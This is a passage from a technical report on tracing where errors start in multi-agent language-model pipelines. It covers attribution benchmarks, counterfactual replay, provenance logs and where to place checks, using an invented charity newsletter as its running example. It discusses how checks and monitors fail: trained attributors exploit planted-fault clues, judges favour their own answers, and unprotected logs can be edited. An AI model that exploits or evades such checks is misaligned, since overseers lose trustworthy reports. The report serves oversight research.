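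t* = min{t : Z(τₜ) = 1}.

### Three ways to read a log

Who&When tests three methods for finding the agent and step at fault. A model can read the whole log at once and name both. It can read the log step by step, deciding after each entry whether an error has occurred and stopping at the first one it finds. Or it can halve the log, choose the half that contains the error, and repeat until one step is left.

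A model that reads the whole log at once can overlook a detail if the log is long. A model that reads step by step may stop too soon. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the error is at step 20, it reaches that step only 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38% of the time. A model that repeatedly halves the log to find the error needs up to six decisions for 52 steps. If it gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all six right only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time.

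*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best results in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than chance, which is less surprising given that a random guess finds the step in about 19% of the shorter logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the first, middle or last step.

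### Replaying a run with one step corrected

Who&When has too few human labels to train a model on. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) therefore uses two automatic methods to produce more than 2,000 labelled failures.

The first way is counterfactual replay, which applies the definition directly. An analyst model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction that should not give the answer away, and the system runs again from that point. If the new run fails, the analyst moves to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success is labeled as the one at fault. The second way is to plant a fault. The researchers corrupt one step of a successful run and let the system continue. If the run then fails, they know which step to blame.

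They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to name the agent and the step from the log alone. Half the reward was for naming the right agent and half for getting close to the right step. A guess one step away earned 61% of the step reward, and a guess three steps away earned about 1%.

Replay has a weakness that the definition hides. Models make random choices, so a run may succeed the second time even if the correction did nothing. Suppose a plain rerun succeeds 10% of the time and the decisive error is at the eighth step. The search tries seven earlier steps first, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds by luck and takes the blame is

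1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

AgenTracer's published procedure tries each correction once. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a safeguard in *ReplayRCA* (2026) that compares each changed step with a rerun of the original, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, instead of relying on a single success.

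### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The table shows how often each method identified the exact step at fault. If a study tested its method both with and without the correct answer, the table gives the results without it, which is the harder test.

| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| Step by step | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |
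| ECHO | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Step by step with GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) introduced ECHO, which gives a panel of models the full text near the step under examination and shorter summaries of more distant steps. Three analysts with different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to focus on detail, then vote, and confident votes count for more. ECHO identified the right agent about 68% of the time. On the longer runs, with the correct answer supplied, it came within five steps of the error in 61% of cases.

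Without being given the correct answer, AgenTracer named the right agent in about 64% of cases. Its advantage over larger models in finding the step at fault is small. On the 58 longer runs, AgenTracer found the step in 12 (20.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 11. On the shorter runs, when neither was given the correct answer, Claude did slightly better than AgenTracer, finding the step in 38.8% of runs.

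CHIEF, from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), turns the log into a graph of which steps depended on which and traces the failure backwards. ReCast records a model's internal activity as it processes each step, and trains a second, smaller network to recognize the patterns that mark the faulty step, rather than relying on a model's stated opinion. Across both sets of runs, ReCast found the faulty step in about 42% of cases.

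Some of the progress comes from better models. When Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, the accuracy of reading step by step rose from 17.8% to 32.0% on the shorter runs. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the faulty step in 45.2% of the shorter runs, about as many as ReCast, though the two tests differed in their details. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) reran ten earlier methods on Who&When and a benchmark of much longer runs. Its own method beat the most accurate of these by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points and used 66–90% fewer tokens. The method follows the handoffs back from the final result, so the model reads mainly the steps that contributed to it.

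### Where a hallucination began

A failed run in Who&When may not contain a falsehood. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on runs that ended in a plausible answer, which is closer to the problem of a publisher with a false sentence in a finished article. Its benchmark has 693 runs, 443 of them with a hallucination, and the task is to identify the step where the hallucination began.

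Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models that read the whole run at once, found the faulty step in 41.1% of cases. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the run step by step, but it used more than three times as many tokens. The type of error mattered more than the method. Five commercial models averaged 54.9% on faulty reasoning and 11.6% on faulty use of tools, such as a missing or incorrect call. A model can see a faulty inference in the text, but to check a tool call it has to work out what state the outside system was in.

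These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary logs. Liu and colleagues had four models judge every run and removed the ones on which all four agreed, leaving the harder cases. But the models do worse on longer runs, and many real runs are longer than the benchmark's average of 7.6 steps. GPT-5 found the step at fault in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with eleven or more.

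### Disputed labels and planted clues

Experts may disagree about which step was at fault. Three experts marked faulty steps for In and colleagues. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might object that an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another might accept either order. The researchers conclude that models look bad at finding the faulty step largely because benchmarks accept only one answer.

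That goes too far for a test that asks for the first decisive error. Their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement. AgentHallu's annotators had to choose one step, and they initially agreed in 77.9% of cases, although suggestions from language models may have pushed them towards the same answer. Such disagreement limits how well any method can score, but it does not explain the gap between 78% and 42%.

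When researchers plant a fault themselves, they know where it is, which avoids disputes. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. ReCast scored 91.4% on the text runs in *Who&When Pro* after training on other runs from the same collection.

Such scores can come from clues left when the errors were planted. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text games. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds almost every error, regardless of what the reasoning contains. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when they added plausible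 reasoning after the error. Untrained models scored below 60% before this change and lost at most nine points.

Natural failures contain fewer such clues. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one step at a time found 65.7% of planted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. AgenTracer was also trained partly on planted faults, but such clues cannot explain its scores on Who&When, because those scores are for natural failures.

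### The definition applied to the drug item

In the charity's item, the drafter wrote 2,120 adults instead of 212, and the planner's check missed the error. Either a correct draft or a correct check would have kept the error out of the final text. Under the definition, the draft is the stage at fault because it came earlier.

That is a reasonable answer about where the error began, but the rule is based on the order of events, which doesn't show whose job it was to catch the error. If the charity replaces the drafter's model and leaves the check unchanged, the next wrong number may get through as well. In *Lacey*, the same rule would point to the outline, but the special master most criticized what the lawyers did after his warning.

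The result also depends on what counts as correcting a step. The planner's brief gave the right number, but the drafter might have kept it if the brief had added "copy the figure exactly". If any helpful change counts as a correction, the label moves to the planning step, which contained no error about the number. Similarly, the stylizer could have restored 212 if it had somehow known what the report said. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that a change can rescue a run without being made at the earliest cause of the failure. CoLFA instructs its model to judge each step by the agent's task and the information it had at the time. By that standard, the stylizer did nothing wrong in keeping the number it received.

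A different problem arises when two stages make separate mistakes. Setting aside the word "proof", suppose the charity counts the item as a failure if anything else in it is wrong. The drafter got the number wrong and the stylizer dropped "may", so correcting only one of these mistakes still leaves the item a failure. The item therefore has no decisive error, because neither correction alone turns failure into success. The charity can avoid this problem by judging each claim separately.

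Separating the claims does not help when two stages would each have produced the same falsehood. Suppose the style guide makes the stylizer open every medical item with "Proof at last", whatever the draft says. Fixing only the plan would not stop the stylizer from adding "proof", and fixing only the style guide would leave the "proof" already in the draft. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It would be absurd to conclude that neither stage contributed. Porter and colleagues define a cause as a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions, and by that test both stages are causes.

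*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, to handle steps that interact. It corrects the steps in every order and credits each step with its average contribution to success. With two stages, there are only two orders.

| Corrected | An error and a missed check | Two separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | Failure | Failure |
| Only the earlier stage | Success | Failure |
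| Only the later stage | Success | Failure |
| Both stages | Success | Success |

The stage corrected first gets all the credit when a check misses an error, while the stage corrected last gets it when there are two separate errors. Averaged over both orders, each stage gets half the credit in either case, so the charity can't tell from the shares whether it needs to repair one stage or two. It should also look at the four outcomes.

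### Repair, retraining and blame

A method that is often wrong can still be useful for debugging. If its suggestion falls within five steps of the error, a developer has about 11 steps to read instead of 52. A wrong suggestion wastes some time, but the developer can rerun the system to check whether the proposed repair works. Zhang and colleagues gave AgenTracer's explanations to three agent systems that had failed a task and let them try again. Over three rounds, their performance improved by 4.8–14.2%. Feedback from an older method that used GPT-4.1 made one of the systems worse.

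Attribution can also supply examples for retraining a stage, if someone checks a sample for the kind of clue that Xu and Gao found. Whether the attribution mistakes lean in one direction also matters. *Verifying the Verifiers* asks judges a simpler question about failed programming tasks: whether the agent or the task itself was defective. The best judge, which could run code, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Weaker judges tended to blame the task when the agent was at fault. An operator who retrained the agent only on the failures that a weaker judge assigned to it would leave out many of its real mistakes.

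When they aren't given the correct answer, ECHO and AgenTracer name the wrong agent about a third of the time, so an operator who billed suppliers on that basis would often bill the wrong one. The judge may also come from one of the suppliers, and the models in *Verification Mirage* were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping a person responsible for consequential decisions about cause, and warns that even a complete log can be matched with the wrong explanation. That person needs the log, the instructions each stage received and the division of duties, which the log may not include.

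A fixed writing chain is easier to investigate than most of the systems in these benchmarks because it has a few steps in a known order and many falsehoods are visible in the text. The charity can trace the wrong number by searching each stage's saved output for "2,120", which first appears in the drafter's. It can find the missing "may" by comparing the draft with the rewrite. Replay is useful when the saved text isn't enough, such as for finding out whether the planner's call for "proof" led the stylizer to drop the hedge. The charity could run the stylizer 20 times on the original draft and 20 times on a draft without "proof", and count how often "may" remains in each set. This requires the same model version and instructions, and the exact text that passed between the stages.

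## A provenance record carried through five models

The charity can find "2,120" by searching each stage's saved output because the stylizer copied the number exactly. A claim that every model rewords is harder to follow. One way to track it is to attach a provenance record, which shows where the claim came from, what supports it and which stages changed it. Cao and Dou (November 2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through five models with and without such a record. The claims changed far less with the record, but the experiment does not show whether the record's information or merely its format made the difference.

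### Five rewrites of an unsupported claim

The claims came from FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims for testing fact-checkers against Wikipedia. Cao and Dou used only those that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim went through five model calls, and each call was asked to write a concise "verified" summary for the next model. No stage received new evidence, so none could verify the claim.

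In one version, a single model handled all five stages. The researchers ran this version with each of five models and averaged the results. In the other version, the five models handled one stage each, always in the same order: Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B.

Both versions ran with text alone, where each model saw only the previous summary, and with an added record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history. Each model given the record had to return it with the claim in JSON, a format with a named field for each item.

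A small language classifier then compared every output with the original claim. If the output and the claim implied each other, the output counted as equivalent. If the output implied the claim but added something, it counted as expanded. If it kept only part of the claim, it counted as contracted. The remaining outputs either contradicted the claim or lost it.

The researchers also measured added detail. They split each output into units, roughly one per statement, and calculated

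U = unsupported units / all units.

A unit is unsupported if neither the original claim nor the evidence implies it. If the claim is that a film came out in 2002, and a model writes that it came out in 2002 and won three awards, U is 1/2. The table gives the results after the fifth stage.

| Final output | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
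|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the claim | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted the claim | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost the claim | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Average U | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

When the five models passed along only text, well over half of the average final output had no basis in the original claim or the evidence, compared with about 3% when they also passed along the provenance record.

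### Why five models changed more than one

In the one-model chains with text alone, 74.73% of outputs were still equivalent after the first stage and 62.67% after the fifth, so about two thirds of the loss happened at the first stage. A model probably changes its own wording less than wording from another source, so the text soon changes little in a chain that repeats one model. In a mixed chain, every stage receives wording from a different model.

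| Stage in the five-model chain | Equivalent, text only | Average U, text only | Equivalent, with record | Full record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93.53% | 0.060 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Gemma | 90.33% | 0.071 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Llama | 79.27% | 0.148 | 100.00% | 99.67% |
| Mistral | 41.60% | 0.466 | 95.80% | 64.60% |
| Granite | 31.33% | 0.590 | 95.73% | 99.93% |

These figures allow a rough test of whether the models made each other worse. Qwen should have done about as well in the first stage of its own chain, where the input and settings were the same. Since all five models averaged 74.73% in that stage, the other four must have averaged about 70%. If each model damaged claims at its first-stage rate, independently of the others, the share still equivalent after all five would be at most

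0.935 × 0.70⁴ ≈ 22%.

The actual share was higher, at 31.33%, so ordinary compounding can explain the mixed chain's poor result without any misunderstanding between models from different developers. The calculation assumes that a model treats another model's summary much as it treats an original claim.

The result still depends heavily on which models were in the chain and where. The equivalent share fell most at the Mistral stage, from 79.27% to 41.60%. Mistral may be poor at this task, or the three earlier rewrites may have left the claims easier to distort. Cao and Dou acknowledge that a fixed order cannot separate the two explanations. Rotating the models through all five positions would help, as would separate results for the Mistral-only chain, which the paper includes only in an average of the one-model chains. Until someone runs that test, the 31% figure applies only to this particular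 sequence of models.

### Copying as an explanation

The record both gave the models information about the claim and replaced free prose with a form that had a box for the claim. A model filling in that box may simply copy what it received.

The results suggest that this happened. Cao and Dou also measured the distance in meaning between each output and the original. With the record, the average distance was 0.000 at each of the first three stages of the five-model chain. Even a light paraphrase normally produces a small distance, so nearly all of these outputs must have repeated the claim almost word for word, and a program that simply copied the claim would have scored at least as well.

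To find out whether the information mattered, the researchers would need a version with the same format but only the claim. They could then add the support status, source, evidence and history one at a time. They did not test any part of the record separately, and they list doing so as future work.

Classifier errors may also make the benefit look larger than it is. The classifier can hardly mislabel an exact copy, but it can label a faithful paraphrase as a change, and paraphrases were more common with text alone. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on 145 outputs, which a language model had labelled and a person had corrected, but the paper does not report that accuracy.

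This method could miss a lost hedge. By its rules, "the drug reduces relapse" should count as an expansion of "the drug may reduce relapse", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. But the classifier needs only a 30% probability of implication in each direction to call two texts equivalent, so it could give these two that label.

A publisher also may not want a faithful copy. The whole unsupported claim survived, unchanged or with additions, in 60% of the five-model chain's final outputs with text alone and in 96% with the record. By that measure, the record made the chain worse. Some of the changes made with text alone may even have been corrections, since a model is right to contradict a false claim.

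The record is therefore useful only if something acts on the label "unsupported". Cao and Dou's system neither checks claims nor stops them. They suggest that later agents or users could pick out the unsupported statements for review, but they did not test whether a model would do this. Gong and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt it. Telling a receiver that a draft came from an unverified tool did not clearly reduce how often it adopted a wrong answer. The five models here are small, at four to eight billion parameters each, and a stronger model might make better use of the label.

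Copying can still help at a handoff. If the charity's drafter had received "212 adults" in a separate field, it might have been less likely to write 2,120. But the stylizer has to change the wording, and the experiment does not show whether a model keeps its prose faithful to a claim in an adjacent field.

### A record that the models must copy

Mistral returned the full record in only 64.60% of its outputs. To pass, an output had to meet five conditions: valid JSON that included a claim, the right support status, the right source, the right evidence, and a history that matched the current stage. The paper does not report which conditions Mistral failed. This matters because a wrong stage count would do little harm, but a change from "unsupported" to "supported" would defeat the purpose of the record.

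The test compares each model's record with the one it received, so a perfect copy of a damaged record can pass. Granite's 99.93% therefore does not mean that the next stage repaired the damage. Cao and Dou do not report how many records stayed intact through every stage, but their figures imply between 64.2% and 64.6%. At least 35.40% of the runs failed at the Mistral stage, and at most 0.40% failed at the other stages combined. The same reasoning gives between 52% and 84% for the one-model chains.

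These failures are a good reason not to rely on models to carry the record. The software that runs the chain already passes text from one model to the next, so it can save that text and write the record itself. FIDES attaches its security labels this way. The models can still receive a copy of the record in case it helps them, but the software should ignore any version they send back. A model like Mistral could then garble its copy without affecting the original.

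Code can reliably record which model it called, when, and with what text. This record alone doesn't show that the stylizer's sentence overstates the drafter's. In their June 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues therefore label every recorded relation by how it arose. Either the software logged it directly, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it, for example by citing a source. They consider declarations the weakest kind, because a cited source may not support the claim.

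Logging in finer detail does not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues point out that no log can record whether a passage supports a claim, because someone has to compare the two. They recommend logging at the step level and using the rest of the budget for making runs replayable and for a fixed procedure for judging support.

### A log for the drug item

The charity's log could have one entry for each claim at each stage. The item contains three claims: that the drug reduces relapse, that the trial had a certain number of participants, and that the result is proof. With three stages, the log would have nine entries. The table shows the three entries for the relapse claim, with invented models and times.

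| Field | Planner | Drafter | Stylizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | Effect-1 | Effect-2 | Effect-3 |
| Wording | "may reduce relapse" | "the drug may reduce relapse" | "the drug reduces relapse" |
| Source passage | Trial report, conclusion | Trial report, conclusion | Trial report, conclusion |
| Parent claim | None | Effect-1 | Effect-2 |
| Model and version | Model P, version 4 | Model D, version 2 | Model S, version 7 |
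| Type of change | Copied from source | Copied | Strengthened |
| Certainty | Possible | Possible | Stated as fact |
| Check result | No check | Passed by planner | No check |
| Time | 10:04 | 10:05 | 10:07 |

To find the missing "may", an editor can search for entries with greater certainty than their parents. Only Effect-3 matches. The editor can then see that the stylizer dropped the hedge, that the source passage was more cautious, and that no check followed. This takes only a table lookup, whereas the attribution methods that analyze a whole run often identify the wrong stage.

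The other six entries show different faults. Size-1 gives 212 adults and Size-2 gives 2,120, with the note "passed by planner", so the drafter introduced the error and the planner's check missed it. Proof-1 has no source passage because the planner added the word. The log therefore shows where each error began, which stage had a duty to check for it, and which supplier's model was involved.

An entry's certainty needs to be compared with both its parent's and the source's. If one stage changes "may reduce" to "probably reduces" and the next changes that to "reduces", each step might look too small to matter. Comparing the last entry with the source shows the full change, and comparing each entry with its parent shows which stage made each part of it.

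The hardest part is matching claims between stages. The stylizer's single sentence contains all three claims, and another model might split or merge claims. A model can also drop a claim, so the log needs entries for deletions. Having a separate model match the claims after each stage is safer than asking each model to mark its sentences with claim identifiers, which again depends on models copying a record correctly.

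That model will make mistakes too, and a judge of certainty like Belem and colleagues' will raise some false alarms. The log should therefore also keep the exact input and output of every stage, so that someone can repeat a disputed comparison. The entries for certainty and type of change are interpretations of that evidence.

### What existing standards cover

A builder can base the format on *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from W3C, the web standards body. It describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the charity's chain, each version of a claim is an entity and each model call is an activity. An agent here is anything that bears some responsibility, so the term covers the charity and its contractor as well as the software. A relation called derivation links a claim to its parent.

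The standard also has a relation for delegation, in which one agent acts for another and the delegating agent keeps some of the responsibility. The charity could use it to record that a contractor ran the stylizer on its behalf, though this record would not establish who is liable.

The standard does not specify when a derivation exists. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint and never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, finding the plan in the drafter's input does not prove that a particular sentence came from the plan.

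Wang and colleagues identify a larger gap in the standard, its lack of a relation for support or contradiction. "The drug reduces relapse" derives from the trial report through two earlier versions, but the report does not support it. A log that records only derivation would show an unbroken line from the published sentence to a respectable source.

OpenTelemetry, a project that standardises how software records its own operation, defines fields for individual model calls in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. These include the model the builder requested and the one that produced the response. Recording both helps if a supplier changes versions without notice. The provider field is less reliable in a mixed chain, because one company's service may run another company's model.

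By default, these conventions leave out the instructions, inputs and outputs. A charity that kept the default would know which model ran at each stage, but without the draft or the rewrite, it could not find where "may" disappeared. It has to start recording the text before anything goes wrong.

Two companion documents add some of the other fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers an agent's name and version and the data source it used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* has fields for a check's name, score and explanation, but links them to a whole model response. So if the planner's check passed the draft, the record would not show whether the check had covered the number.

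| Field in the drug log | PROV-DM | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and its parent | Entities linked by derivation | No field |
| Source passage | An entity | Data source only |
| Model and version | Possible as an agent's details | Dedicated fields |
| Type of change | Derivation, with subtypes such as revision and quotation | No field |
| Certainty | No field | No field |
| Check result | No field | For the whole response |

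A builder could therefore combine the two, using OpenTelemetry's fields for the model calls and W3C's structure for the links between claims. Certainty and support could be added as custom fields, which W3C's standard allows. OpenTelemetry's field names may still change, so the log should record which version it follows. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice, directs readers to a new repository for the conventions, and TrueFoundry, a supplier of AI infrastructure, advises against treating them as final.

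Current systems have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that tools for checking claims mostly compare final answers with retrieved documents, while security tools such as FIDES track how data moves but often do not assess whether it supports a claim. In the charity's case, a claim-checking tool could find the overstatement without showing which stage introduced it, and a security tool could show the data's route without finding the overstatement. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests the complete path from evidence to final answer. The survey covers only a selection of work, so other systems may do better.

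### Tampering, privacy and cost

Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems, and none established that the logs were protected against later changes. Without that protection, whoever runs the chain could edit, shorten or reorder them. This matters little when a builder is debugging its own system, but it matters more if the charity uses its log to demand money from the stylizer's supplier, or if a court orders the charity to disclose it.

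A common protection is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the function that produces the code, then

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. The charity could hide an edit by recalculating them, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party each time it publishes an item. The supplier can then detect any later change.

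This protects only what the charity logged. Wang and colleagues also warn that a protected log can still contain a wrong judgement. If the comparison model labels the stylizer's change "copied", the fingerprint preserves that mistake along with the rest of the log.

Saved text can include personal data, confidential documents and passwords. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the log, which allows stricter access rules for the text. The charity can also set a date for deleting the text. The fingerprints would remain, but nobody could check the deleted wording, so the charity should keep the text at least as long as it expects complaints.

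The record of a short newsletter item takes little storage if the charity saves the trial report once and refers to it in each entry. Judging the claims takes more computation. An article with 20 claims and three stages needs 60 comparisons with the previous version, or 120 model calls if the judge model is given each pair in both orders, as in Belem and colleagues' study. An operator that cannot do this for every article can save every text but record the certainty and type of change only for a sample of articles and for those that draw a complaint.

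## Dividing the checks in a planner, drafter and stylizer chain

A provenance record lets an editor trace a fault that someone has already noticed. To stop faults before publication, the charity has to decide where to put its checks and what evidence to give each one. Network engineers faced a similar choice about where to check data for damage, and *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) set out a principle that engineers still use.

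### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk can return bad data, a program can copy it wrongly, and the network can lose or alter part of it. They propose checking the finished copy instead of reinforcing every step. The receiving computer reads the copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short code that depends on the whole file. If it differs from the original's checksum, the computers copy the file again.

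This one check covers every step. The network cannot replace it, because the network has no access to what happens on the disks. In general, if only the endpoints have the information needed to perform a function completely, they must perform it. Checks along the way only improve performance. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time, so catching each loss early avoids many resends of the whole file.

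Relying on intermediate checks can be dangerous, as a failure on a network at M.I.T. showed. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. Then one gateway began swapping two bytes about once in every million while copying data internally, after one check and before the next. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

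The charity's stylizer resembles that gateway because it dropped "may" after the planner's check. The charity needs a check after the last rewrite, however good the earlier ones are.

The analogy with copying a file breaks down when it comes to evidence. A checksum can verify a copied file because the copy should be identical to the original, but a newsletter item is supposed to differ from the trial report, and a checksum can't compare their meaning. The published item also doesn't contain the evidence needed to check it, so an end-to-end check has to compare it with the report.

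A model checking claims also misses many faults, unlike a checksum, which misses almost none. When the final check misses errors, earlier checks reduce the number that readers see as well as the repair work needed. Running a chain again also differs from resending a file, because it produces a new text that may contain new faults.

Moors argues in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”* that trust matters too. If another company runs the stylizer and reports that its own check found no problems, the charity cannot see what that check compared.

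### Counting the faults that survive

Let fᵢ be the number of faults that stage i is expected to introduce, and eᵢ the share of them that escapes every later check. The expected number of faults in the finished text is

S = Σ fᵢ·eᵢ.

Software engineers use the same idea. *A COQUALMO-based Case Study and Derived Decision Support Scheme* builds on a 1999 model that predicts how many defects remain in a program from how many the developers introduce and remove.

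Suppose the charity produces 100 items with three claims each. The planner introduces 20 faults, the drafter 10 and the stylizer 20. A first-handoff check compares the plan with the trial report and catches 80% of the faults present. A final check compares the finished item with the report and catches 60%, since rewriting makes faults harder to detect, as it did in the financial chain. These numbers are invented, and for now every repair succeeds. The surviving faults are:

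- first-handoff check only: 20 × 0.2 + 10 + 20 = 34
- final check only: 50 × 0.4 = 20
- both: 20 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.4 = 13.6

The final check is less accurate but removes more faults, because 30 of the 50 appear after the first check has run. At these catch rates, a single check would work better at the first handoff only if the planner introduced more than three quarters of all faults. Singh and Pawar planted all the errors in their experiment before the first handoff.

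Whether to pay for both depends on the price. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* derives a rule for a model in which a text is either sound or faulty. A check is worth its price κ when

κ ≤ λ(1 − g)μρ,

where λ is the cost of a faulty text, μ the chance that the text arrives faulty, ρ the share of such faults that the check catches, and g the chance that the next stage spoils the text anyway. With λ = $20, μ = 0.2, ρ = 0.8 and g = 0.1, the first-handoff check is worth up to $2.88 per item. If a final check would catch 60% of the same faults later, that falls to about $1.15, which should still be far more than one model call on a short report costs. The paper tests its rule only on simulated data.

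False alarms reduce the benefit of an added check. In the example, adding the first-handoff check to the final check prevents 6.4 faults. If the first check also wrongly changed 2% of the 280 sound claims in the plans, it would add 5.6 faults, and about 2.2 of them would escape the final check. Adding the first check would therefore prevent a net 4.2 faults.

### When two checks miss the same faults

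The figure of 13.6 assumes that the two checks miss faults independently. At the other extreme, the more accurate check's misses are all faults that the other check misses too. *The Six Sigma Agent* mixes these extremes with a correlation ρ (a different quantity from the catch rate above). Extending its formula to checks with different miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of faults that escapes both is

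(1 − ρ)·m₁m₂ + ρ·min(m₁, m₂).

The table applies this to the charity's 50 faults. The last row replaces the first-handoff check with a second final check that also catches 60%.

| Checks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Final only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First handoff and final | 13.6 | 14.8 | 16 |
| Two final checks | 8 | 14 | 20 |

Shared misses do little harm when the checks are at different places, because only the planner's faults pass through both. They matter much more for two final checks. That arrangement is the best choice in the table if the misses are independent, but the second check is useless if it misses the same faults as the first. The two arrangements perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.58, so the charity needs some idea of how often different models make the same mistakes.

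### How often different models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

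Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer or when both were accurate. Upgrading two checkers can therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, since nearly all models tend to choose certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead estimates how often other models would agree on each question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, it still finds more shared errors than this stricter baseline predicts.

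Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models share fewer errors. Two texts with common patterns compress better together than separately, so they used compression to measure how similar the models' answers to open-ended questions were, after allowing for how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning showed no such trend. The method is only a rough guide, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for ability and meaning.

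Answering multiple-choice exams is quite different from checking a newsletter. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 real claims with relevant evidence and some passages about other claims. They measured how much two models' errors fell on the same claims, on a scale where 0 is the overlap their accuracy alone would predict and 1 is complete overlap. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.78, while the 27B model and a 9B model from the same Qwen family scored only 0.52.

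The two larger models were similar mainly in their caution. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described their prison sentence without naming them. Both larger models answered that there was not enough information, while the 9B model accepted the claim, as the human annotators had. Overall, the 9B model was right on 186 claims, compared with 156 for the larger model from the same family and 157 for Gemma. The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off step-by-step reasoning, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

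If the charity's two final checkers overlapped as much as Qwen 27B and Gemma, about 17.4 of the 50 faults would survive, compared with 14.2 if they overlapped as much as the two Qwen models. These figures are rough, because the study counted every wrong verdict and the charity's formula counts only missed faults. But they show that the developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models err independently.

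### Mixed groups compared with one-family groups

Jamshidi (2026) compared the two kinds of group directly in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Six agents answered factual questions over five rounds and read each other's answers between rounds. The defence in the last column checked claims, gave less weight to unreliable agents and temporarily removed the worst.

| Group of six agents | Hallucination rate, no defence | Hallucination rate, with defence |
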